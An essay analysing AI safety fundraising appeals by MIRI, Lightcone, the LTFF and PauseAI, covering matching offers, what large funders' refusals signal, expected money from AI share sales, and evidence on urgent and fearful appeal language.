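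Kuhn, whose doubts helped persuade MIRI to drop matching in 2015, found seven field experiments on matching and thought many had serious flaws. One was the trial of small matches, where he saw possible problems in how the researchers assigned people to groups and signs that they might have tried several analyses before finding a result. Another trial was far too small. He still expected a match to have some effect, because it shows that someone else supports the charity and gives people a reason to act now. He thought it would increase the number of gifts but not their size.

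If a match mainly persuades more people to give small amounts, it would add little to a drive where 50 people give most of the money.

A large donor may also help by showing that the charity is worth supporting. Karlan and List discuss this explanation in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*, citing a 2002 experiment by List and Lucking-Reiley. In that experiment, announcing that a charity already had more of the money it was seeking increased giving, while offering donors a refund linked to the goal had no clear effect. Drethelin's $150,000 at the start of Lightcone's drive worked like the announced money. Lightcone received it regardless of what others gave, and it may have encouraged them as much as a match would have. Thiel's offer to MIRI in late 2014 was part gift and part match.

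None of the AI safety drives had a control group, so their records can show that donors claimed a match, but not how much they would have given without it. Donors' accounts provide a little evidence. One wrote under the LTFF's appeal that the 2:1 rate was "additional reason to donate", while another, who made a fairly large gift, later called the matching money a small bonus.

A proper test of matching would be difficult at this scale. In 2013 MIRI had 9,860 people on its mailing list, and about 200 gave. If it had offered a match to half the list, and the match had persuaded a fifth more people to give, there would have been about 120 donors in that half and 100 in the other. A gap of that size appears by chance about one time in six. Comparing the amounts given would be even less reliable, because one gift like Drethelin's in either half would outweigh the match's effect.

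## What the appeals show about the choices of large funders

Donors may treat a large funder's support as a sign of quality, which could be one reason matching offers work. They can also treat the lack of it as a warning. Foundations employ people to study AI safety groups full-time, so when one of these groups asks the public for money, readers may wonder why foundations haven't funded it.

### Four explanations

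A large funder that did not meet a group's full request may have judged the group's work poor. It may have liked the work but feared for its own reputation, or wanted other donors to share the cost. It may also have lacked the staff to assess the request or the money to meet it. The group's appeal can look much the same in each case, so a donor needs other evidence to tell which reason applies.

| Why the funder held back | What one would expect to find | Clearest case |
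|---|---|---|
| It judged the work poor | a review of that group, with reasons; funders with other concerns also refuse | MIRI, 2016 |
| It feared for its reputation | the funder drops a whole kind of work, good and bad alike; less exposed funders still pay | Lightcone, 2024 |
| It wanted others to share the cost | a partial grant, a match or a fixed share of the budget | LTFF, 2023 |
| It lacked staff or money | long queues and no open applications; grants rise when the funder hires | the LTFF's small grantees |

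Most cases fit more than one row. Open Philanthropy published a poor opinion of MIRI's papers in 2016 but still gave MIRI a grant, and a year later it was sharing MIRI's costs with other funders. In 2023 it wanted the LTFF to depend less on its money, and it lacked the staff to make the fund's small grants itself. PauseAI is the hardest to place, because the only account of why the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) declined to fund it is second-hand.

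Outsiders sometimes attribute a funder's refusal to concern about reputation when the funder had another reason. One EA Forum user wrote that supporting AI Safety Camp, a training programme, would be "political suicide" for Open Philanthropy because of an organiser's public stances. Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy, who had evaluated the camp, replied that its leaders' involvement in Stop AI protests had not been a factor in the decision not to fund it.

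Some appeals don't follow a refusal by a large funder. Forethought asked for money with Coefficient Giving's endorsement, and MIRI's 2025 drive had SFF's largest matching pledge.

Good Ventures' withdrawal from several areas in 2024 affected many groups at once. Dustin Moskovitz explained the decision in an EA Forum thread, *An update from Good Ventures*, and objected when readers reduced his reasons to "PR risk". He wrote that energy, attention, stress and political influence were also limited, and "more finite than capital". As an example, he said that many people in San Francisco resented him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but in 2019 his foundation had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later backed him.

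Moskovitz had once suggested endowing an independent grantmaker so that critics couldn't hold him responsible for its choices, but his team convinced him that critics would do so anyway. This makes concerns about reputation hard to separate from a shortage of staff. Much of what ran short was Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's own attention, which hiring more grantmakers doesn't increase.

Moskovitz also wanted other donors to share the burdens of funding, both financial and non-financial. Oliver Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from working on SFF and Lightspeed Grants, which were meant to bring in more donors, and had declined to fund Lightspeed's development. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear it and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. If a funder leaves before other donors have arrived, its grantees have to find them quickly, and a public drive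 is one of the few ways to do that.

### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic can reason from a refusal to a low opinion of the group:

1. Large funders have looked closely at these groups, or at others much like them.
2. They still have money to spend.
3. If the group's next dollar would do as much good as the funder's weakest grant, the funder would therefore have paid.
4. It didn't, so the group is probably worse than anything the funder supports, and donors should give elsewhere.

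A commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes*, an EA Forum thread, explained that Good Ventures used to approve almost every grant Open Philanthropy recommended. If Open Philanthropy recommended nothing for a group, one could roughly assume that most of its staff thought the money would do more good elsewhere. That assumption stopped being safe once Good Ventures began ruling out areas itself.

Large funders also vary widely in how closely they examine groups. Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research in 2016. In SFF's 2026 round, Zvi and the other evaluators faced over 200 applications after a first filter. SFF expects each evaluator to spend about 30 hours on a round, or about nine minutes per application. Zvi spent more than that, sometimes several times more, and still felt "starved for time". A refusal from that round is weak evidence about a group the evaluators didn't already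 know. Many groups get no review at all from some large funders, since by one estimate only a tenth of the LTFF's stronger applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy.

Large funders still have money but may not have enough staff time to spend it well. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, says its technical AI safety team tripled its headcount in about a year. He says its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, while the good done per dollar stayed about the same. Some of the extra $100 million probably went to projects that didn't exist a year earlier. The rest could have done as much good in 2024 if someone had been free to assess the grants. Even in November 2025, the team had only three people investigating grants.

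Coefficient Giving also believes that some of the work it can't fund is better than some of the work it does fund. It estimates that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal dollar on AI safety. By that estimate, the sceptic's conclusion is wrong for those groups. But Coefficient chose them as the best of what Good Ventures leaves out, and it wants outside donors to follow its advice. The estimate doesn't support the case for a group that Coefficient turned down and doesn't recommend.

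The argument works best for an established group that a funder has studied on its merits and was free to support. MIRI in 2016 nearly fits this description. Even then, a refusal reflects the funder's opinion, and Open Philanthropy gave MIRI money partly because it thought its own review might be mistaken.

### Where the replies fall short

Groups that were refused funding can answer that the funder denies quality was the reason. Good Ventures wrote that its exits were "not reflective of the value of their work" and that it was very likely missing significant opportunities. But a funder has good reason to be kind to groups it stops funding. Moskovitz told the forum that he considered all the areas valuable in expectation. He also said that he had cut work where he had low conviction and saw the "highest pain potential", and that he had disagreed with the results of grants too often to trust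 the process by default. His opinion of the work was therefore one reason for the cuts, though not the only one.

If a refusal had nothing to do with quality, that removes a point against the group but doesn't add one in its favour. Suppose a donor thinks half the groups of some kind are worth funding, and that a funder who assesses them properly refuses 20% of the good ones and 80% of the others. After a refusal by this funder, the chance that the group is good falls from 50% to 20%. If the funder refuses every group of that kind, the refusal carries no information and the chance stays at 50%. If the donor can't tell which happened, and thought both equally likely beforehand, the chance is 40%. So at best, this explanation returns donors to the opinion they had before they heard about the refusal, and they still have to judge the work. Rose was unsure whether Open Philanthropy would have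 renewed Lightcone's grant, so donors' initial opinion of Lightcone shouldn't be too high.

Another reply is that evaluators often have to recuse themselves. About half of SFF's evaluators have historically been unable to recommend money to Lightcone. In 2025, two of the six evaluators in SFF's Main Track ran MIRI, so presumably at most four could support it, which makes the track's $46,000 slightly weaker evidence against MIRI. But the evaluators who recuse themselves are mostly friends of the group, whose support would have been weaker evidence. A donor can correct for recusals by looking at the average recommendation of the remaining evaluators. Recusals also can't explain why a group that few evaluators know received nothing.

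The third reply, that funders avoid some kinds of work entirely, is most convincing for politics. As a private foundation, Good Ventures can't pay for political campaigns and has little room to fund lobbying, so it would have to refuse even an excellent campaign. The reply is less convincing for protest, since a funder may avoid all protest groups because it doubts that protests work, which is a rough judgement of quality.

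The choices of funders with similar aims and fewer constraints can help settle such cases. The Future of Life Institute has supported PauseAI, and SFF's evaluators have continued to recommend grants to Lightcone, so quality probably doesn't fully explain either group's difficulties. However, SFF gave PauseAI US nothing in its main 2024 round, after several smaller grants, which is evidence that quality was a factor unless SFF was applying a rule of its own.

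### When a funder comes back

In October 2025, Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Open Philanthropy, announced that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds. It would also consider more right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as futurism, case by case. It is unlikely that all this work was poor in 2024 and became good within about a year, so the reversal supports Good Ventures' claim that its exits weren't mainly about quality.

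Moskovitz's $10 million gift to MIRI in early 2026 is harder to interpret. It came about six years after the last large grant to MIRI that Open Philanthropy had recommended, but it isn't necessarily an admission that the gap was a mistake, because MIRI lived on large cryptocurrency gifts for most of that time and had little need to ask for money. By early 2025, however, Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours was naming MIRI among the groups that Good Ventures no longer funded, so a request then would probably have failed.

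The gift also funded different work from the research Open Philanthropy had doubted. By then MIRI had stopped most of its mathematical research and was writing books and drafting treaties, so the gift isn't evidence that the 2016 reviewers misjudged its papers.

MIRI wrote that both its strategy and the world had changed significantly since 2019. Changes in the world can't fully explain the gift, because they should have helped similar groups too, and PauseAI, which makes a similar demand, was down to four months of funding that June. The gift also came months before the Hugging Face attack and the surge of public concern in September. The change in MIRI's strategy therefore explains more, although MIRI's size, record and well-known leaders may also have made it an easier choice than PauseAI.

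Moskovitz's approach had changed too. In 2024 he wrote that he didn't want to be "responsible for that community anymore", even if leaving meant giving up some good grants. In 2026 he gave to MIRI, joined Jaan Tallinn in funding SFF, and planned to give through Lightcone Commons. He may have found ways to support such work that took less of his attention, or come to think it more urgent. MIRI's announcement doesn't include his reasons.

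Whatever its reasons, a large funder's refusal can quickly go out of date. A donor who passed over MIRI in December 2025 because its old funder had done so would soon have seen Moskovitz give it more than the whole drive had raised.

### Refusals that donors never hear about

Public appeals give a skewed picture of refusals because most refused applicants never make one. In the year to March 2023, about 600 applications to the LTFF alone ended without a grant, and presumably few of those applicants ran a public drive. Groups that do run one usually have an audience and someone to write the appeal, and they can often explain why they lack a grant without making themselves look bad.

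An organisation has little reason to tell donors that a funder found its work weak. Donors know what the reviewers thought of MIRI's papers because Open Philanthropy published their assessments. Lightcone reported in its appeal that it had lost a funder for political reasons, which may well be true, but a group that lost one for poor results would be unlikely to say so.

Funders also have reasons to keep quiet. Moskovitz told the forum that he would rather be "less legible" than publish details that gave people more to attack. This left anonymous commenters and groups that had been refused funding to explain many of his decisions. One commenter, who wouldn't reveal their sources, claimed that Open Philanthropy's staff had heard that certain areas were closed altogether, not just to Good Ventures' money. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy was open to working in those areas with other donors.

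Both kinds of silence hide refusals based on quality, so such refusals are probably more common than the cases here suggest. A donor who knows nothing else about a refused group should therefore lean towards the sceptic's view, but less so if the funder has publicly ruled out that kind of work, or if the group is so new or small that probably nobody has studied it.

### The money expected from AI share sales

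Lack of money may soon be the reason for far fewer of large funders' refusals. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of charitable money that depend on Anthropic's share price. The table shows the value of all three at the price on 23 November.

| Source | Approximate value | When it could reach charities |
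|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of the company | $74 billion | no timetable yet |
| Shares pledged by employees, and the company's match | $70 billion | mostly from spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $118 billion | up to a year after the listing for most of it, and the founders can change their minds |

OpenAI was also planning to go public. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that, before Anthropic's sale, Berger had projected that the two listings would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated at least $37 billion a year from the leading American AI firms.

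Most of this money will probably go to other causes. Charities working on poverty and animal welfare are already preparing for it, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KSL. But AI safety is a small field. If its nonprofits received 1% of the employees' shares and the match, they would get about $700 million, compared with the $409 million Coefficient Giving granted for AI safety in 2025.

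The money may also arrive slowly. Employees can put their shares into donor-advised funds, which don't have to pay out anything in a given year. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expects the sense of danger around AI to make these donors feel more urgency, but he told the Associated Press that few tech executives had "actually managed to empty the safe".

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten said in September, before Anthropic's sale, that billionaires had most of the obvious things covered. Zvi's experience on SFF's 2026 round seems to contradict this. He found the opportunities much better than in earlier rounds and would have been happy to see his choices receive vastly more money than SFF had. Both could be right if the well-known groups have enough money and the groups still short of it are newer or less familiar. Zvi was also recommending how to spend other people's money,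 so his standard may have been lower than a small donor's.

Alexander had no list of the partisan groups and candidates he considered exceptions, so donors who agree with him still have to find good ones.

New donors won't necessarily fill the remaining gaps. Zvi expects that, without guidance, they will choose safe projects that are easy to explain, miss small and unusual ones, and often give nothing for years. They will also need advice, and Hazell estimates that only about 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. A small group could therefore get no money, even in a well-funded field, because nobody has time to read its application.

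Large funders may also leave gaps because of where their money comes from. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and the new money Berger expects comes from the companies such groups examine. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, though they moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. Some people in the EA community expect donors who made their money at Anthropic to favour technical research over campaigns to stop companies like it.

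Anthropic's own gifts don't quite fit a simple version of this worry, because it gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. But those safeguards would let Anthropic keep building its models, unlike the pause that PauseAI wants.

Most Anthropic employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, so groups that need money this winter can reasonably say that donations from those employees haven't arrived yet. That explanation will become less convincing once the restrictions end. By 2028, an established research group that asks the public for its basic budget will need a good answer for sceptics who ask why large funders aren't covering it. A protest group will be able to explain its appeal more easily, because the new money won't remove foundations' reasons for avoiding such groups.

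## Urgent language in the appeals

Some groups ask donors to give now because, they say, the new money won't arrive before spring 2027. Most appeals give other reasons to hurry. Lightcone warned that it would run out of money, and Habryka wrote that if its 2025 drive raised less than $1.4 million, "I expect we will shut down". MIRI warned that its match from SFF would expire and that it would "only receive the grant funds if it can be matched by donations". MIRI also told donors that the world may have little time left and that "the next few years may be an especially important window of opportunity".

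Donors can check some of these claims more easily than others. A charity's accounts show how long its money will last, and a matcher can confirm the terms of its offer, but nobody can confirm how much time is left to prevent an AI catastrophe.

### Did the warnings come true?

| Appeal | Warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LTFF, 2023 | good projects would go unfunded | donors filled the match; the fund was less short of money within two weeks |
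| Lightcone, 2024 | it needed $3 million, and might have to borrow | raised about two thirds; institutions helped with the rest, and it didn't borrow |
| PauseAI US, 2024 | money would last only until the end of December | raised $100,000 and carried on |
| Lightcone, 2025 | it would probably close below $1.4 million | its donation page reached about $1.46 million; it stayed open |
| MIRI, 2025 | it would lose the match if donors didn't fill it | donors filled it on the last day |
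| PauseAI, 2026 | money would last until October | unclear |

In its 2024 appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone Infrastructure estimated that it needed about $3 million for the next twelve months. It spent $3.1 million net of venue income in 2025. It could not predict how much other funders would help after the drive fell short.

The 2025 warning is harder to test because the donation page's total finished only about $57,000 above the line. Habryka had also allowed an exception if Lightcone received firm promises of more money. Closing would have been partly his choice, since he wrote that he didn't expect to be "up for running" LessWrong on a much smaller budget in the long run. Such a warning can be sincere and still put pressure on donors, because the person who gives it also decides whether it comes true. In Lightcone's favour, cutting staff doesn't reduce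 the $1 million a year it owes in mortgage interest.

The LTFF's warning was about its applicants, and the fund published examples of projects it would have to turn down. The warning soon went out of date. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, a post about the shortage of employers in the field, describes the fund as "quite resource-constrained" but adds in a bracketed update that it may now be less short of money.

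PauseAI's warning reached its volunteers as well as its donors. One reader of the appeal by da Rui and Fournes asked how the group was telling local organisers that the money would run out in October, and what would happen to their projects. Volunteers have as much reason to want an answer as donors do, and a public warning may lead some volunteers to leave.

None of these cases shows what would have happened without the money, because in nearly all of them money arrived. MIRI's 2016 drive also missed its lowest target, and donors closed that gap by Christmas. A group that closes for lack of funds may leave no public account, so the recorded cases probably make rescue look more reliable than it is. The LTFF, the only organisation in the table that has closed, had about $3.7 million in hand when it did.

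Forethought's 2025 appeal was much calmer. It gave the date when its money would run out, more than a year away, and said extra funding "could be unusually helpful at the moment" because it was in the middle of a hiring round with strong candidates. A donor could check that claim by asking how many people Forethought wanted to hire and when it would decide.

### Did the matches really expire?

The clearest test of whether a match really expires would be one that donors failed to fill. MIRI's donors filled theirs, so SFF had no unclaimed money to keep. Lightcone's donors seem to have left close to half of SFF's smaller match unclaimed, and the EAIF was still far from filling its match when the LTFF's ran out. It is unclear whether Lightcone or the EAIF later received the unclaimed part in another form.

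A new match may also follow one that has expired. MIRI offered one about every six months in 2013 and 2014. After the poker players' match of 2017, a partly different group of players offered another, and MIRI (2018) gave donors until 29 December to use it, two days before the end of its own drive. A donor who missed one of these offers could no longer claim that money, but could reasonably expect another offer before long. The urgency was greater in 2025, when MIRI hadn't run a drive for six years and had no obvious next one.

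### From a research mission to "weeks, not months"

In its earlier drives, MIRI rarely urged donors to act quickly for the world's sake. MIRI (2017) described its mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human AI "has a positive impact on the world", and the next year's appeal referred to the technology's "potential humanitarian benefit". Fear of catastrophe motivated the research, but the appeals were mostly about researchers, budgets and fundraising targets.

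By 2025, MIRI was telling donors that "the default outcome is lethal" and calling the competition between AI companies a "suicide race". This followed MIRI's move from research to warning the public.

Campaigners have since described much shorter timeframes. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything* urged readers to contact journalists and policymakers over "a matter of days, not weeks or months". In late November, Gates wrote that more funding for grassroots groups would be useful "in terms of weeks, not months". Five days later, in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez (2026) said that next year "could be the last year that we might get to make a difference". She was asking listeners to change careers, and added that there might be more time.

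These writers are describing different time limits. Rodriguez meant the time before AI companies might build systems that nobody can control. The September post was about public attention, which can fade in a week regardless of what happens with the technology. Gates thought there was probably little time left to slow AI, and the "weeks" referred to how soon money would help. Readers who treat these as the same deadline may think the writers are predicting the end of the world by January.

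There is some evidence behind the growing alarm. In November, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that the field's worst fears had moved from perhaps a decade away to the next few years. It described a report from METR, whose researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, as the most influential new evidence. The researchers concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. But Anthropic had redacted the most important data, so outsiders couldn't check the estimate. Even most people who fear an AI takeover thought the extreme risks were more likely a few years away than a few months.

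Gates's reason for hurrying was that moving money takes time and turning it into results takes longer. That is a good argument for giving early if the window lasts a year or two. If it lasts only a few weeks, a donation made now would mostly pay for organisers who start work after it has closed. A grassroots group can spend some money quickly, on travel or advertising, but it can't train a new organiser in a fortnight. So donors who accept the need for speed should ask what the group would spend the money on this month.

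### Reserves for a future that may not come

Although MIRI says time is short, it wants two years of reserves. It explains that reserves let it plan more confidently, hire people, start longer projects and balance fundraising against its other work. These are ordinary reasons, and good ones. A policy expert with a secure job is more likely to join a group that can pay them for two years than one with four months of money left. Without such reserves, Trazzi had to wait for each round of gifts before he could hire editors for his film.

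MIRI also made a milder claim about time than those of late 2026. It said the next few years "may" be especially important, and two years of spending falls within that period. A gift added to the reserves MIRI already expected to hold would have paid for work from about April 2027 if no other money arrived.

The question is harder after the large gifts of early 2026. With about $26 million and spending of $8 million a year, MIRI would still have about $10 million at the end of 2027. If a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that it will be too late to change anything by then, the expected loss from holding that $10 million is about $5 million, and the security it provides must be worth at least that much to justify holding it. If the donor puts the chance at 10%, the expected loss is only about $1 million.

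MIRI couldn't avoid this problem simply by spending everything at once. It projected spending at most a little over $10 million in 2026, and at $10 million a year it would still have $6 million left at the end of 2027. Hiring too quickly might waste more than waiting does. The criticism applies better to donors who say that 2027 is probably the last year that matters and then add to reserves for 2028.

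Reserves also protect nonprofits if AI progress disappoints. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had given an estimate of 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspected that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth was tied to AI, so a crash might shrink their giving, as FTX's collapse had ended the Future Fund's. The world would probably also have more time in that case, and money saved for 2029 would be useful. Chen's post also included the comment that funding might be worth much less in such a world. MIRI has kept most of its reserves in stocks and bonds, so a crash could shrink those too.

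A long reserve is therefore compatible with thinking that disaster may come soon, but not with being certain that it will. Zvi wrote in *AI #195* about the belief that there is no time, "If you fully believed that, you would act differently." Most of these groups seem to act as if they might have two years or ten, which is sensible. Their appeals would be more accurate if they mentioned both possibilities.

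### Experiments on deadlines

MIRI raised a third of the money from its 2025 drive on the last day, which was also the last day of the tax year. Researchers can separate the effects of the two deadlines by randomly assigning people different drive deadlines.

Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2022), in *Procrastination and the non-monotonic effect of deadlines on task completion*, invited people to fill in an online survey that would earn a donation for charity. Some people had a week, some had a month and others had no deadline. Those with no deadline responded most often, and those with a month responded least. The researchers thought being given a month made people feel they could put the survey off, and they then forgot it. Damgaard and Gravert (2017), in *Now or never!*, tested deadlines in a Danish charity's emails and text messages. Shorter deadlines didn't bring in more gifts, and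 people mostly gave soon after the message or not at all.

These results suggest that adding "only three days left" to an email does little by itself. They apply best to someone who might give $50 on impulse. A person deciding whether to send MIRI $5,000 may spend weeks comparing charities and have an accountant concerned with the 31 December tax deadline. Unlike a deadline invented by the charity, the tax deadline changes the cost of that donor's gift.

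### Experiments on fear

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), which combined 127 papers with about 27,000 participants, mostly on health, found that frightening messages tend to change what people think and do. The average effect was modest, at 0.29 standard deviations. Fear worked better when the message also told people they could do something about the danger, and when it asked for a single action instead of a repeated one. A one-off donation is closer to a single action than a monthly pledge is.

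A large trial on climate change is closer to a fundraising appeal, because it measured whether people would do something that took effort. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Reading gloomy facts about climate change raised people's willingness to share information on social media by about 12%, more than any other approach. Participants could also do a dull on-screen task, and the more they completed, the more trees the researchers paid to plant. None of the approaches increased how much of the task people did, and the gloomy facts reduced it.

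If the same is true of AI, frightening language would help MIRI spread its warning, which was the purpose of its book, more than it would help its fundraising drive. But the climate participants were members of the public recruited for a study. Many AI safety donors already believe the warning, some since finding it through LessWrong years ago, so an appeal reminds them of the danger more than it shocks them. The result is more relevant to the new donors that the grassroots groups hope to find.

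Dire messages may also make some people doubt the danger. Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, gave 97 students articles about global warming that ended with either catastrophe or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is fair became more sceptical after reading the catastrophic version. The study was small, but it supports MIRI's decision to add that the situation "is not hopeless" after warning that "the default outcome is lethal".

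### Can enormous stakes justify any request?

The ethical objection is that a claim about human extinction can be used to justify asking anyone for anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky named a version of this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's telling, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for an enormous reward the next day. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger raises the reward until even a tiny chance of receiving it seems worth the wallet.

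AI safety groups differ from the mugger because they think the danger is likely. Their case is weakest on how much a donation reduces that danger. Suppose a $1 million donation to one group lowers the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 80 lives on average, at $12,500 each, which would make the group an outstanding charity. If the true figure is one in ten billion, each life costs $1.25 million. Nobody can measure the reduction, and the stakes are so large that almost any guess produces an impressive result.

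The stakes are also the same for every group working on the problem. They may be a reason to give to AI safety instead of another cause, but they don't help a donor choose between MIRI, Lightcone and PauseAI, or judge whether any of them needs the money before Christmas. An appeal that is mostly about extinction leaves out the information a donor needs to make that decision.

The defence of urgent appeals is that the people making them believe in the danger and are only stating it. MIRI anticipated the charge of exaggeration, writing, "We are not exaggerating for effect." It gives the same warning when it isn't asking for money, in briefings to politicians and in a book that cost far more than it earned. Shapira takes no pay from his show, and Habryka gave up his salary. Toning down the warning for donors would mean telling them less than the staff believe, and many donors would object to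 that more than to the urgent language.

This convincingly answers a charge of dishonesty, but it doesn't settle whether the belief is right, and sincere people can put others under more pressure than cynics do. Rodriguez told listeners that she didn't think she could live with herself if she spent the last year "not giving this my all". She was describing her own choice, but a frightened listener with a family to support could easily hear an accusation. The same reasoning can become dangerous in other people, as Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discussed after an attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026. The large campaign groups condemn violence, and asking for money is very far from it. Still, a group that tells people everything is at stake has some duty to tell them what it isn't asking for, including gifts they can't afford.

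### What repeated alarms do to trust

People may stop responding to warnings that don't come true. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes in areas with different false alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher, probably because fewer residents took shelter.

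A successful fundraising warning can look like a false alarm. Lightcone warned of serious trouble in 2024 and of closure in 2025, and survived both times partly because people gave. Donors might dismiss a third warning as habit even if it were just as accurate. An organization can help prevent this by reporting how it spent the money, as Lightcone did when it compared its spending with its projection.

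Charities can also lose donors by sending too many messages. *The Hidden Costs of Nudging* (Damgaard and Gravert, 2018), another experiment with a Danish charity, found that reminders brought in more gifts but also made more people leave the mailing list. A charity that counts only the money from its latest email will miss these lost subscribers.

Warnings about the world itself carry the most risk to credibility. If the predicted disaster happens, there may be no later drive in which the people who predicted it get credit. Each year without a disaster makes them look less reliable, even if they put the chance at only one in five. Rodriguez's hedge protects her somewhat, but people are more likely to remember "the last year" than the sentence after it. Donors will be able to look back at her claim in December 2027, when the same groups will probably be asking for money again.
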